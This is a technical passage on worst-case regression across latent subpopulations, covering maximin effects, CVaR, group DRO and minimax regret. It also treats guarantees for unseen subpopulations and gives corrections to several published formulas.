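Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose constructing groups in the hope that some of them will be pure, meaning that all their observations share one coefficient vector. If the data have a time order, the groups are blocks of consecutive observations. If not, they are random subsamples of $m$ observations each. The subsamples can overlap, so the analyst can draw as many as desired. The penalised maximin estimator then treats the groups as known subpopulations.

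Only some coefficient vectors need a pure group. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call a set of coefficient vectors essential if its maximin effect equals that of all the vectors together. Their Pareto condition requires that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, each vector in some essential set has a group containing only observations with that vector. In the running example, the essential set consists of (1, 3) and (1, −1). With $p$ covariates, $p$ vectors are guaranteed to be enough only if the maximin effect is non-zero, although Meinshausen and Bühlmann state the result without this condition. For example, with two covariates, the vectors (1, 3), (1, −1) and (−1, 0) have a maximin effect of zero, and all three are needed.

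Under this condition, their Theorem 3 bounds $\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|_\Sigma^2$, the squared distance between the estimate and the maximin effect. For bounded covariates and normal noise, the bound has the same form as their bound on the shortfall for known subpopulations, with $K$ replaced by $G$, the number of constructed groups. It holds with probability at least $1-3\alpha-\gamma$. Impure groups do little harm because their average coefficients still lie in the convex hull, where $\beta^*$ explains at least $V^*$. The pure groups prevent any very different predictor from appearing better.

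The theorem also states that the same quantity bounds the shortfall in worst-case explained variance, but the proof does not establish this because it wrongly assumes that the smallest explained variance over the essential vectors is no larger than the smallest over all vectors. Suppose most observations have coefficients (1, 0) and a few have (1, 11). The maximin effect is (1, 0), which is also the only essential vector. The estimate (1, −0.1) is at a squared distance of only 0.01 from the maximin effect, and its explained variance is 0.99 for most observations but −1.21 for the few. A valid bound on the shortfall is $2dL+d^2$, where $d$ is the distance of the estimate from the maximin effect and $L$ is the largest distance from the maximin effect to any coefficient vector.

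### How many random groups are enough?

The most favourable case for random groups is contamination. A share $1-\epsilon$ of the observations have the coefficient vector $b^*$, the rest have other vectors, and $b^*$ is the maximin effect. One group free of contamination then satisfies the Pareto condition. A random group of $m$ observations is clean with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$, so all $G$ groups contain contamination with probability

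$$\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^m\big)^G.$$

This is at most $\gamma$ when

$$G\ge\frac{\log\gamma}{\log\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^m\big)}.$$

The formula in the paper has $\log(1/\gamma)$ in the numerator, which would make the required number of groups negative. The corrected formula gives the numbers below for 5% contamination and 95% confidence. The last column is the bound from Theorem 3 for $b^*=(1,0)$, $\sigma=1$, $\alpha=0.01$ and $\kappa=1$, the lowest possible cap.

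| Group size | Chance that a group is clean | Groups needed | Bound on squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 7 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 505 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 0.0035% | about 85,000 | 4.2 |

None of these bounds is informative, because the estimate $\hat\beta=0$ would be at a squared distance of 1. Larger groups reduce sampling error, but the number of groups needed soon becomes impractical. With only 0.1% contamination, 109 groups of 3,600 are enough, and the bound falls to about 0.77, which is informative.

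The formula also treats the groups as independent, although they come from the same data. If exactly 50 observations in a dataset of 1,000 are contaminated, an analyst would need nearly 290,000 groups of 200 instead of 85,000.

The running example is much harder because each coefficient vector requires its own pure group. A random group of 10 comes entirely from subpopulation 2 with probability $0.25^{10}$, about one in a million, so 95% confidence takes about three million groups. Groups this small are also noisy. Among millions of them, the estimated coefficients point in every direction by chance, so the estimator returns (0, 0).

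For magging, Bühlmann and Meinshausen use the weaker condition that the maximin effect lies in the convex hull of the groups' average coefficients. In the example, one group with at least three quarters of its observations from subpopulation 2 is enough to satisfy it. About one in 2,400 random groups of 10 observations qualifies, but the chance is below $10^{-23}$ for a group of 100, so random grouping does not work under this condition either.

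### Consecutive blocks

Pure groups are far more likely when the observations are ordered in time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider a process with $J$ possible coefficient vectors. At each new observation, the current vector is kept with probability $1-\delta$ and otherwise redrawn at random from the $J$ vectors, possibly giving the same one again. The analyst cuts the $n$ observations into $G$ equal blocks.

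A run of $2n/G$ observations with the same vector must contain at least one whole block. The chance that a run is too short is at most $2n\delta/G$. The chance that a given vector does not appear early enough to leave room for such a run is at most $\exp\{-\delta(n-2n/G)/J\}$. Adding these failure probabilities over the $J$ vectors, and allowing $\gamma/2$ for each kind of failure, gives the conditions

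$$G\ge\frac{4n\delta J}{\gamma},\qquad\frac{\delta(n-2n/G)}{J}\ge\log\frac{2J}{\gamma}.$$

The second condition in the published paper has the reciprocal of the logarithm instead of the logarithm. For two vectors and $\gamma=0.05$, this makes the right-hand side 0.23 instead of 4.4, so series too short to show both vectors reliably would satisfy the condition.

Suppose there are a million observations and two vectors, and $\delta$ is 1 in 10,000. The first condition requires 16,000 blocks of about 62 observations, although the coefficients change only once every 20,000 observations on average. The condition is stricter than necessary because its derivation relies on a single run of each vector, when each has about 25 runs. Using 100 blocks of 10,000 would almost certainly be enough, since about 61% of them would be pure.

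If the coefficients drift smoothly, no block is exactly pure. Shorter blocks are closer to pure but give noisier estimates.

### Exchange rates and company reports

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested blocks on the exchange-rate data described earlier, which covered ten years of trading in currency, share and commodity futures. They used two thirds of the data for training, split it into three blocks, and fitted the maximin estimator without a penalty. Each block covered about two years of trading, so probably none was pure. The better test performance is therefore evidence that the method can work when the theorem's conditions are not met.

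The plots comparing the methods show the running total of the response multiplied by the prediction, with predictions rescaled to a common size. A steady upward slope means the predictions correlate with the response throughout. But rescaling hides whether the original predictions were too large, so the plots cannot show that explained variance was positive in every period. The fit also came from the reweighting procedure, which only loosely approximated the worst case here.

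The other experiment used 10-K reports, the annual reports that US companies file with the financial regulator. The response was the volatility of a company's share price in the year after the report, relative to its volatility before. The covariates were the frequencies of between 1,000 and 4,272,227 words and word pairs. The experiment used 3,000 reports for training and just over 16,000 for testing.

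Since nobody had grouped the reports, Meinshausen and Bühlmann chose the number of blocks by cross-validation:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves.
2. Divide one half into $G$ consecutive blocks and compute the maximin estimate from them.
3. Divide the other half into five consecutive blocks and record the smallest explained variance among them.
4. Repeat for 100 random splits, and choose the $G$ with the highest average.

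They compared the result with a fixed choice of three blocks and with pooled lasso and ridge regression. With the lasso penalty, average performance was similar, but the pooled fit varied more across sets of reports. The pooled fits also lost more accuracy between training and test data. With 10,000 covariates or fewer, the pooled lasso selected no covariates, while the maximin estimator still found some signal. For the lasso, choosing the number of blocks by cross-validation made little difference compared with using three.

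These results are weaker evidence about the worst case than they may seem. The evaluation sets were random draws of 500 reports, and random sets of that size all have nearly the same mix of any latent subpopulations, so the differences in results between them mostly reflect chance. The maximin estimates also used the shortcut for very heavy penalties, whereas the pooled fits used a penalty chosen by cross-validation, so the smaller drop on test data may be due to the penalty instead of the maximin criterion. Testing on separate years or industries would have been more informative.

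### Every subpopulation above a minimum share

A different approach does not try to find the subpopulations. It assumes only that each makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, and protects every possible subpopulation of that size. The average loss in such a subpopulation cannot exceed the average over the share $\alpha$ of observations with the highest losses. If $\ell$ is the squared error of one observation, then

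$$R_k(\beta)\le\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha E\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero and the best $\eta$ is the loss above which the worst share begins. The right-hand side is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of the loss. It needs no labels, and minimising it over $\beta$ is a convex problem.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar bound using the chi-square divergence, which is the variance of the weights that turn the data distribution into another one. It takes the worst case over all distributions with a divergence of at most $(1/\alpha-1)^2$. A smaller limit would be enough, because weights between 0 and $1/\alpha$ that average 1 have a variance of at most $1/\alpha-1$. For $\alpha=1/4$, the limit would be 3 instead of 9.

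They were concerned that people who get poor predictions may stop using a service, which shrinks their share of the data and makes the next model's predictions even worse for them. They tested this with an autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English. A thousand online workers used it to type tweets and rated it. In a simulation based on these ratings, their method raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users willing to continue from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the majority. However, the workers typed tweets assigned to them and may not have spoken the dialect themselves.

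### Why the worst case follows the noise

The weakness of this approach is that observations can have high losses by chance, so the worst quarter of the data need not resemble any real subpopulation. Hashimoto and colleagues note that their bound is fairly tight when losses vary much more between groups than within them, and loose when a group with a low average loss includes some very high losses.

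Squared error in regression usually varies a lot within groups. The table shows this for the running example with normal covariates and noise, where subpopulation 2 has share $\alpha=1/4$.

| Predictor | Risk in subpopulation 1 | Risk in subpopulation 2 | Average loss of the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled (1, 2) | 2 | 14 | 16.6 |
| Lowest CVaR, about (1, 1.6) | 3.0 | 11.8 | 16.2 |
| Minimax regret (1, 1) | 5 | 9 | 17.6 |
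| Group DRO (1, 0.5) | 7.25 | 7.25 | 21.0 |

Minimising CVaR moves the predictor only from (1, 2) to about (1, 1.6). The group DRO predictor has the lowest risk in the worse of the two real subpopulations, but the highest CVaR of the four predictors. Its errors have the same distribution in both subpopulations, so three quarters of its worst observations come from subpopulation 1, and their losses are high only because of large covariate values and unfavourable noise. The CVaR guarantee is valid, since 11.8 is below 16.2, but an analyst with labels could have reduced the largest risk to 7.25.

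Outliers make the problem worse. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to predict reoffending from 5,049 court records, and found that CVaR and the chi-square method were less accurate than ordinary training and very unstable. Both methods became stable after the researchers removed 1,000 observations that ordinary training fitted worst. Flipping a fifth of the remaining labels then hardly affected ordinary training but badly harmed both worst-case methods.

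Their remedy, DORO, discards a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the observations at each training step, those with the highest losses, and applies CVaR or the chi-square method to the rest. In a task with 162,770 photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst of 16 demographic and other groups was 54% for ordinary training, 66% for CVaR and 72% for CVaR with DORO. These figures depend on labels, because Zhai and colleagues chose the final models by their accuracy in the worst group of a labelled validation set. They tried several ways of choosing without labels and found none satisfactory.

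Trimming can also remove the people the method should protect, if a real minority makes up less than $\epsilon$ of the data. Even for larger groups, the theoretical guarantee is limited. For $\alpha=1/4$ and 1% outliers, the bound of Zhai and colleagues on the largest risk is never below about $1.2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is an upper limit on the root mean square of the loss. Any predictor satisfies a bound of $2\sigma$.

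With constructed groups, contamination by observations with unusual coefficients can only shrink the maximin effect towards zero, provided at least one group is free of them. CVaR, by contrast, moves towards observations that fit badly. The maximin effect does not have the same protection against gross errors in the response, for which Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a robust estimate of the explained variance in each group.

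### Subpopulations that differ in their covariates

One way to avoid selecting observations for their noise is to restrict the worst case to subpopulations defined by covariates alone. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) replaces each observation's loss in the CVaR formula with $E[\ell\mid X]$, the average loss among observations with the same covariates. An observation then counts as hard only if similar ones are also hard to predict.

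They illustrate the difference with a line through the origin and one covariate $x$. For 85% of observations, $x$ is between 0 and 1 and the response is $x$ plus noise of variance 1. For the other 15%, $x$ is between −1 and 0 and the response is exactly $-x$. The pooled line has slope 1. Its average absolute error is about 0.8 in the majority, all due to noise. In the minority its average absolute error is 1, although a line of slope −1 would have no error there. The worst case over individual losses selects mainly noisy majority points. The worst case over average losses is unaffected by the noise in individual points and leads to a line that fits both sides reasonably well.

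But this version assumes that the relationship between covariates and response is the same in every subpopulation, and maximin effects exist because it may not be. In the running example the average response given the covariates is $X^\top\beta_{\text{pool}}$ with $\beta_{\text{pool}}=(1,2)$, so

$$E[\ell\mid X]=\big(X^\top(\beta-\beta_{\text{pool}})\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X).$$

The pooled predictor minimises this for every value of the covariates, so it is optimal for any minimum share, and subpopulation 2 gets no protection.

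Duchi and colleagues extend the method to hidden variables that change the average loss at given covariate values by at most $\delta$. As $\delta$ grows, the method approaches the worst case over individual losses and becomes sensitive to noise again. If the covariates in the running example are always 1 or −1, the pooled predictor has an average loss of 5 at every covariate value but a risk of 14 in subpopulation 2, so $\delta$ must be at least 9. The right $\delta$ cannot be determined from the unlabelled data.

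Estimating $E[\ell\mid X]$ is also difficult. If each covariate value has many responses, such as ratings of the same item by many people, a simple average works. Otherwise the method has to use observations with similar covariates, which requires the average loss to change smoothly with the covariates. The error in the main guarantee shrinks at best like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $n$ observations and $d$ covariates. With ten covariates, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data.

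In their experiments, the method did much better than this rate suggests. In simulations with up to 50 covariates, it had lower worst-case losses than both alternatives once there were more than 1,000 observations. On court records, they measured the classification error in the worse half of each of seven demographic splits, such as young and not young. Compared with ordinary training, training on the worst case over individual losses raised this error by 1 to 11 percentage points. The covariate version lowered it by about 1 to 3 points in six of the splits, but not in the split by youth. The gains are modest, and the results cover only two settings of the smoothness constant.

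### Minimax regret without labels

An analyst who has group labels can use regret to remove the influence of unavoidable noise. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), for example, compares each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group, because groups with fewer medical tests on record are harder to predict. Without labels, the analyst cannot fit the best predictor for each group separately.

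Agarwal and Zhang replace labels with a list of weight functions. Each function $w$ assigns a weight to every possible observation, and reweighting the training distribution by $w$ gives one distribution that might occur in future. Their method, minimax regret optimisation, fits the best predictor for each weight function and then minimises the largest regret over the list. The theory assumes that:

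- the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the prediction;
- no weight exceeds a known limit $B$;
- the list is finite, and the set of possible predictors is not too complex.

For squared error and a convex set of predictors, such as linear ones with bounded coefficients, the regret under every distribution on the list is then, with high probability, at most

$$R^*+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*BD}{n}}+\frac{BD}{n}\right).$$

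Here $R^*$ is the minimax regret in the population, and $D$ measures the complexity of the predictors plus the logarithm of the length of the list. The factor $B$ accounts for the extra error from learning about a distribution from data that rarely resemble it. If one predictor is best for every distribution, $R^*$ is zero and the error shrinks like $1/n$. Agarwal and Zhang prove that minimising the largest risk cannot generally achieve a faster rate than $1/\sqrt n$ under the same assumptions, because the noise makes each risk harder to estimate than a difference between two risks.

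This guarantee is strong, but it depends on the list of weight functions. In the running example, the two subpopulations correspond to two weight functions, with limits of 4/3 and 4. Given these functions, the method would recover the minimax-regret predictor (1, 1) from unlabelled data. But to write them down, the analyst would need to know how the response depends on the covariates in each subpopulation, which is what the analyst was trying to learn from the data.

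The list is more realistic when the weights come from outside knowledge. Agarwal and Zhang give the example of data on past decisions, where a policy chose each action with a known probability. The weight for another policy is its probability of choosing that action divided by the original policy's probability. An analyst may also know how the ages of future patients could differ from those in the sample. But weights that depend only on covariates cannot represent changes in the coefficients, and in the running example they give the pooled predictor again.

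No list is needed if we allow every weight function with values up to $B=1/\alpha$. Agarwal and Zhang give a formula for the largest regret in this case, which has the same form as CVaR but uses the difference in loss between the chosen predictor and its best competitor. Noise still matters, because the worst-case weights can now fall on observations where noise happens to look like signal.

Suppose there is one covariate, equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the response is pure normal noise with variance 1. The least-squares coefficient is about 1.27 in the quarter of observations with the largest product of covariate and response, and about −1.27 in the quarter with the smallest. Adding a true coefficient $b$ shifts both values by $b$. The minimax-regret predictor is still $b$, by symmetry, but its largest regret is 1.6 even though there is only one real population. The maximin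 effect over all possible quarters of the data is zero whenever $b$ is between −1.27 and 1.27, so protecting every quarter would erase any signal weaker than that.

Agarwal and Zhang also propose dividing each regret by the weight limit $B_w$ of its distribution. Suppose the limits are 2 and 20 and one predictor is best for both distributions. Without scaling, the error bound for both is proportional to 20. With scaling, it is proportional to 2 for the distribution closer to the training data. But if no predictor is best for both, scaling allows ten times as much regret in the more distant distribution, which may be the one where protection matters most.

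Even without full group labels, an analyst may know a collection of possible groups defined by the covariates, such as all combinations of age band and region. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) studies this case for yes-or-no predictions. The groups may overlap, and the guarantee limits how far the error in each group can exceed that of the group's own best predictor. This limit is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so if it is 1 percentage point for a group with a tenth of the population, it is 10 points for a group with a hundredth.

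## Which unseen subpopulations the guarantees cover

With labelled data, an analyst can give a worst-case guarantee for every observed subpopulation. But the predictor may be used on a subpopulation that contributed no data, such as a hospital that opens next year. Whether the guarantee covers the new subpopulation depends on how it relates to the observed ones.

### Mixtures of observed subpopulations

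The simplest unseen subpopulation is a mixture of the observed ones. A share $q_1$ of the new hospital's patients resemble those of hospital 1, a share $q_2$ resemble those of hospital 2, and so on. Freni and colleagues prove that the worst mixture for risk, negative explained variance or regret is always one of the observed subpopulations. Earlier work on group DRO had established the first two cases, and the result for regret is new.

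The risk is an average over individual cases, so in a mixture $P$ with weights $q_k$ it is $R_P(\beta)=\sum_kq_kR_k(\beta)$, which cannot exceed the largest $R_k(\beta)$. The same argument works for negative explained variance, because $E[Y^2]$ averages in the same way.

Regret takes one more step, because the best predictor changes with the mixture. The lowest risk in the mixture satisfies

$$\min_b\sum_kq_kR_k(b)\;\ge\;\sum_kq_k\min_bR_k(b),$$

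since on the right each subpopulation has its own best $b$, while on the left all must share one. Subtracting both sides from $\sum_kq_kR_k(\beta)$ shows that the regret in the mixture is at most the weighted average of the regrets in the observed subpopulations, and so at most the largest of them. In other words, regret is convex in the distribution. Each observed subpopulation is itself a mixture with all the weight in one place, so the largest loss over mixtures cannot be smaller than the largest observed loss either, and the two are equal.

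In the running example, the minimax-regret predictor (1, 1) has a regret of 4 in both subpopulations. If a new subpopulation has a share $w$ of its members from subpopulation 1, its least-squares coefficients are $(1,4w-1)$ and the regret of (1, 1) is $(4w-2)^2$, which is 1 for $w=1/4$ and 0 for $w=1/2$.

The equality holds for every predictor, so the predictor with the best worst case over the observed subpopulations also has the best worst case over all their mixtures. The proof does not need linear predictors or a common Gram matrix. For linear predictors, the guarantee also covers any new subpopulation whose second moments of the covariates and the response match those of some mixture, because all three losses depend only on these moments.

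Fries and colleagues prove a similar result for principal component analysis, covering unseen subpopulations whose covariance matrix is a weighted average of the observed ones. They tested a regret-based fit on measurements of the carbon dioxide, water vapour and energy that ecosystems exchange with the atmosphere, using some climate regions for fitting and others for testing. Across 20 splits, it improved the worst-case explained variance in the unseen regions by a median of 16.6% compared with a pooled fit, while average performance in the fitted regions fell by a median of 7.5%. The unseen regions' covariance matrices were not guaranteed to be close to weighted averages of the fitted ones, so the method can help even where the theorem may not apply.

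### Weighted averages of regression functions

Mixing distributions also fixes the noise, which is why a new subpopulation with coefficients (1, 1) and a noise variance of 1 is not a mixture in the running example. Wang and colleagues extend the guarantee to such cases. They consider the regression function $f_k(x)$, the average response in subpopulation $k$ at covariate values $x$, and require only that the new one is a weighted average of those observed:

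$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=\sum_kq_kf_k(x),$$

with the same weights at every $x$. They state the result for explained variance. Freni and colleagues show that it also holds for regret if the available predictors include all these weighted averages, and for risk if the noise variance is constant. All three versions assume that every subpopulation has the same covariate distribution.

The reason is again linearity or convexity, this time in the weights. For a predictor $f$, the negative explained variance in the new subpopulation is

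$$E[f(X)^2]-2\sum_kq_kE[f_k(X)f(X)],$$

which is linear in the weights. The regret is

$$E\Big[\Big(\sum_kq_kf_k(X)-f(X)\Big)^2\Big],$$

which is convex. Both are largest when all the weight is on one observed subpopulation. The risk equals the regret plus the new subpopulation's noise variance, which the weights do not determine.

The guarantee for risk can fail when an unseen subpopulation has a larger noise variance. In the running example, the group DRO predictor (1, 0.5) has a risk of 7.25 in both subpopulations. Suppose an unseen subpopulation has coefficients (1, 1), in the middle of the hull, and a noise variance of 12. The predictor's risk there is $0.25+12=12.25$. The other two guarantees still hold, since the regret of 0.25 is below the largest observed value of 6.25, and the explained variance of 1.75 is above the smallest observed value of −0.25. The predictor also no longer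 minimizes the largest risk, because (1, 1) would lower it to 12 over all three subpopulations.

Constant noise is sufficient for the guarantee to hold, but not necessary. With coefficients (1, 1), the guarantee of 7.25 holds as long as the noise variance is at most 7, the residual variance of the equal mixture. Freni and colleagues give a simpler example of failure, in which the unseen subpopulation is a noisier copy of an observed one. Relying on group DRO in new places therefore requires some limit on the noise there.

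All three guarantees can fail if the covariates change. In the earlier example with coefficients (2, 0) and (0, 2), the best worst-case predictor has a regret of 3.2 in the observed subpopulations. Its regret rises to 10.4 when the covariates of the first subpopulation are paired with the coefficients of the second, even though those coefficients are in the hull.

If the analyst has covariates from the new subpopulation, the covariate-shift maximin effect solves this problem by using their distribution instead of those from the old subpopulations. For linear predictors, the covariate distributions may differ as long as they have the same Gram matrix.

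When the covariate distributions differ, the two kinds of guarantee also cover different subpopulations. Suppose one hospital has mostly old patients and another mostly young ones. In a mixture of the two, most 80-year-olds come from the first hospital and most 20-year-olds from the second. The mixture's regression function therefore averages the two hospitals' regression functions with weights that change with age, instead of fixed weights.

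### Draws from a super-population

Both guarantees assume the observed subpopulations are fixed. Mo and colleagues instead model them as independent draws from a super-population, such as hospitals drawn from a larger collection of possible hospitals. They target the largest regret over every subpopulation the super-population can produce, including those with coefficients outside the hull of the observed coefficients.

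To see what sampling does, let the coefficients in the running example be $(1,t)$, with $t$ uniformly distributed between −1 and 3. The best predictor for the whole super-population is still (1, 1), with a largest regret of 4. An analyst who sees $K$ subpopulations, and knows their coefficients exactly, will choose the midpoint between the smallest and largest $t$ drawn. The averages over repeated draws are:

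| Subpopulations observed | Largest regret among those observed | Largest regret in the super-population |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.29 | 4.40 |
| 40 | 3.62 | 4.20 |

The observed figure is too optimistic, because the draws rarely reach the ends of the range. Assif, Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case*, note that any minimax problem solved on sampled cases gives an optimistic value. The largest loss in a sample can never exceed the largest loss overall, so the sampled minimax value never exceeds the true one.

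The maximin effect is easier to find here. It is exactly (1, 0) once the draws include both a positive and a negative $t$, and 20 draws miss one of the signs only about 0.3% of the time. This requires the first coefficient to be constant. If that coefficient varied too, the maximin effect would depend on its lowest values, and the analyst would again have to estimate the edge of a range.

### How rare can the worst cases be?

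A sample can reveal the worst case only if subpopulations close to it are not too rare. Write $Q_\xi(\beta)$ for the regret of $\beta$ in a randomly drawn subpopulation $\xi$, and $Q_{\max}(\beta)$ for the largest regret in the super-population. Mo and colleagues require that for every $\beta$ and all small $t$,

$$\Pr\big\{Q_{\max}(\beta)-Q_\xi(\beta)\le\nu t\big\}\ge1-e^{-t^\alpha}.$$

The right-hand side is close to $t^\alpha$ when $t$ is small. The constant $\nu$ sets the scale, and a larger $\alpha$ allows near-worst cases to be rarer.

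For one fixed predictor, the chance that all $K$ draws miss the worst case by more than $\nu t$ is at most $e^{-Kt^\alpha}$. This bound is about 5% when $t=(3/K)^{1/\alpha}$, so the gap between the observed and the true worst case shrinks like $K^{-1/\alpha}$. In the uniform example, $\alpha$ is 1, and doubling the number of subpopulations halved the average excess regret from 0.40 to 0.20.

The problem is much easier if the super-population contains only a few distinct subpopulations. If each draw gives subpopulation 1 with probability 3/4 and subpopulation 2 with probability 1/4, then 11 draws include both with more than 95% probability.

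The analyst chooses the predictor after seeing the draws, so the guarantee has to hold for all predictors at once. For linear regression with bounded coefficients and well-behaved tails, Mo and colleagues show that the largest regret in the super-population exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p+\log K}{n_{\min}}}+\Big(\frac{p\log(K/p)}{K}\Big)^{1/\alpha},$$

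where $p$ is the number of covariates and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest observed subpopulation. The first term is the familiar error from estimating the observed subpopulations. The second comes from not having seen the others, and more data from the same subpopulations cannot reduce it. A million patients from each of 20 hospitals still represent only 20 hospitals.

The same two sources of error appear in the simulations, which tested the predictors on 10,000 newly drawn subpopulations. The worst-case regret levelled off as the number of observations in each of 25 observed subpopulations rose from 100 to 1,600. It kept falling as the number of observed subpopulations rose from 25 to 400, with 1,000 observations in each.

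### How many subpopulations are enough?

The result for linear regression assumes that draws land close to every possible subpopulation often enough. If all subpopulations share the same Gram matrix and their coefficients spread smoothly over $p$ dimensions, the share of subpopulations within a distance $t$ of a given one is proportional to $t^p$. Then $\alpha=p$, and the second error term shrinks roughly like $K^{-1/p}$. At that rate, with five covariates, halving the term takes $2^5=32$ times as many subpopulations, or 3,200 instead of 100. With the logarithm included, this increase would cut the term by only about 42%.

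Mo and colleagues analyse kidney transplant data from 100 centres, with about a dozen patient and donor characteristics. With $p=12$ and $\alpha=12$, doubling the number of centres would reduce the term by about 3%, and the United States has only a little over 200 kidney transplant centres. If the Gram matrix also varies freely, its $p(p+1)/2$ separate entries add to the dimension. With five covariates, the total dimension is 20, and halving the term requires about a million times as many subpopulations.

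These figures can be too pessimistic, because finding the largest regret only requires draws near the outer edge of the super-population. *Uniform Behaviors of Random Polytopes under the Hausdorff Metric* (Brunel, 2015) studies how well the convex hull of random points fills the region they come from. For points spread evenly over the region, the error in the hull's average width shrinks like $K^{-1/p}$ if the region has flat sides and corners, and like $K^{-2/(p+1)}$ if its boundary is smooth. In five dimensions, halving the error takes 32 times as many points in the first case and 8 times as many in the second.

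Points rarely fall near a corner because they must be extreme in every coordinate at once. The slow rate is therefore realistic if each coefficient varies independently within its own range, but too pessimistic if the coefficient vectors fill a ball or an ellipsoid.

Brunel's results also apply to the maximin effect, which the theorem of Mo and colleagues does not cover. When subpopulations share a Gram matrix, the explained variance of $\beta$ is linear in the subpopulation's coefficients. Its lowest value in the super-population is therefore below its lowest observed value by at most $2\|\beta\|_\Sigma$ times the largest distance from a possible coefficient vector to the hull of the observed vectors. Brunel shows that this distance shrinks like $(\log K/K)^{1/\alpha}$ if enough of the super-population lies near the edge in every direction, where $\alpha$ now describes how quickly the share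 near the edge falls.

### Covering most new subpopulations

A weaker promise needs far fewer subpopulations. Suppose again that we know the coefficients of the observed subpopulations exactly. At most $p+1$ of them determine the minimax-regret predictor, in the sense that removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. Now take $K+1$ draws and set one aside at random as the unseen subpopulation. Its regret can exceed the largest regret among the rest only if it is one of those $p+1$, so the probability of this is at most

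$$\frac{p+1}{K+1}.$$

With five covariates and 100 observed subpopulations, the bound is about 6%, however the coefficients are distributed. In the uniform example, where only one coefficient varies, the formula with $p=1$ gives 2/21 for 20 draws, which is exactly the chance that a new $t$ falls outside the observed range. The bound does not limit how far the regret can exceed the observed maximum.

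*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) builds this kind of guarantee into its criterion. The method minimises a chosen quantile of the risk across subpopulations, aiming for good performance with high probability instead of in the worst case. This is reasonable if occasional failures are tolerable, but less suitable when the subpopulations are hospitals and each failure harms all of one hospital's patients.

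### Outside the hull and the super-population

The super-population guarantee covers only subpopulations that the sampling can produce. If the hospitals all come from one country, a hospital abroad is not another draw from the same super-population. Assif and colleagues point out that no number of draws will include the worst case if the sampling distribution puts no probability near it. The draws also have to be independent, and fifty hospitals run by five companies may be closer to five independent draws than to fifty.

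The guarantees based on the hull weaken gradually outside it. If the Gram matrix is common and the new coefficients are a distance $\delta$ from the hull, the regret of the minimax-regret predictor is at most $(\sqrt{R^*}+\delta)^2$, and the explained variance of the maximin effect is at least $V^*-2\delta\sqrt{V^*}$. In the running example, $\delta=0.5$ raises the regret bound from 4 to 6.25 and lowers the guaranteed explained variance from 1 to 0.

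The direction matters as well as the distance. If the new coefficients are (1, 100), the maximin effect (1, 0) still has an explained variance of 1, but the minimax-regret predictor has a regret of 9,801. If they are (−3, 1), the maximin effect has an explained variance of −7 and the minimax-regret predictor has a regret of 16. The observed subpopulations place no limit on $\delta$, so any limit has to come from knowledge of why the subpopulations differ, such as which variables an intervention can change and by how much.

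## Checking a fitted predictor on data

An analyst has to test a fitted worst-case predictor on data not used to fit it. The error bounds for such predictors are often too loose to show how well a particular fit works, and the guarantees for new subpopulations depend on assumptions that may be wrong.

### Two ways to hold out data

The simplest check is to hold out some observations from every subpopulation, fit the predictor to the rest, and compute its loss on the held-out observations separately for each subpopulation. Sampling from every subpopulation matters because a random tenth of all the data could include very few people from a small hospital. This check covers the observed subpopulations and their mixtures.

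To learn how well a predictor works at new hospitals, the analyst has to leave out whole hospitals, fit the predictor to the others and test it on the ones left out. If nearby hospitals resemble each other, leaving out one at a time makes the test too easy, because that hospital's neighbours stay in the training data. Leaving out a whole region is closer to using the predictor somewhere new.

It helps to compute the average risk, largest risk, smallest explained variance and largest regret for both pooled least squares and the worst-case fits. Agarwal and Zhang show that minimising the largest risk does not guarantee a small regret everywhere, so a predictor that does well on one criterion can do badly on another. Comparing the worst-case fits with the pooled fit shows how much average accuracy is lost by protecting against the worst case.

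### Estimating regret

Regret is harder to measure than risk because the analyst must also estimate the lowest risk achievable in the subpopulation. If the analyst estimates it by fitting the subpopulation's own coefficients on its $n$ training observations and testing them on new data, the estimate is too high by about $\sigma^2p/n$, so the regret comes out too low by the same amount. If the analyst instead fits and tests the coefficients on the same $m$ held-out observations, the regret comes out too high by about $\sigma^2p/m$.

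With 12 covariates, a noise variance of 1, 300 training observations and 100 held-out ones, the first estimate is too low by about 0.04 on average and the second is too high by 0.12. If the true regret is 0.03, the first estimate averages about -0.01 and the second 0.15, five times the true value. Computing both gives a rough range for the regret. If a subpopulation was left out of the training data entirely, the analyst can fit a separate predictor on half of that subpopulation's data and compare it with the original predictor on the other half.

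The problem is worse for flexible predictors such as regression trees. A regression tree divides the covariate space into regions and predicts one number in each. To estimate a tree's regret, Freni and colleagues fit a separate tree in each subpopulation and subtract the separate tree's average squared error on the same observations from the original tree's risk. If each region of the separate tree contained only one observation, its error would be zero. The estimated regret would then equal the risk, and minimising the largest regret would be the same as group DRO.

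### Why the largest estimate is too high

Suppose a predictor has the same risk in 100 subpopulations. The risk estimates still differ by chance, and the largest of 100 independent, normally distributed estimates is on average 2.5 standard errors above the true risk. With 100 held-out observations per subpopulation and normal prediction errors, the standard error is 14% of the risk, so the largest estimate is on average at least 35% too high.

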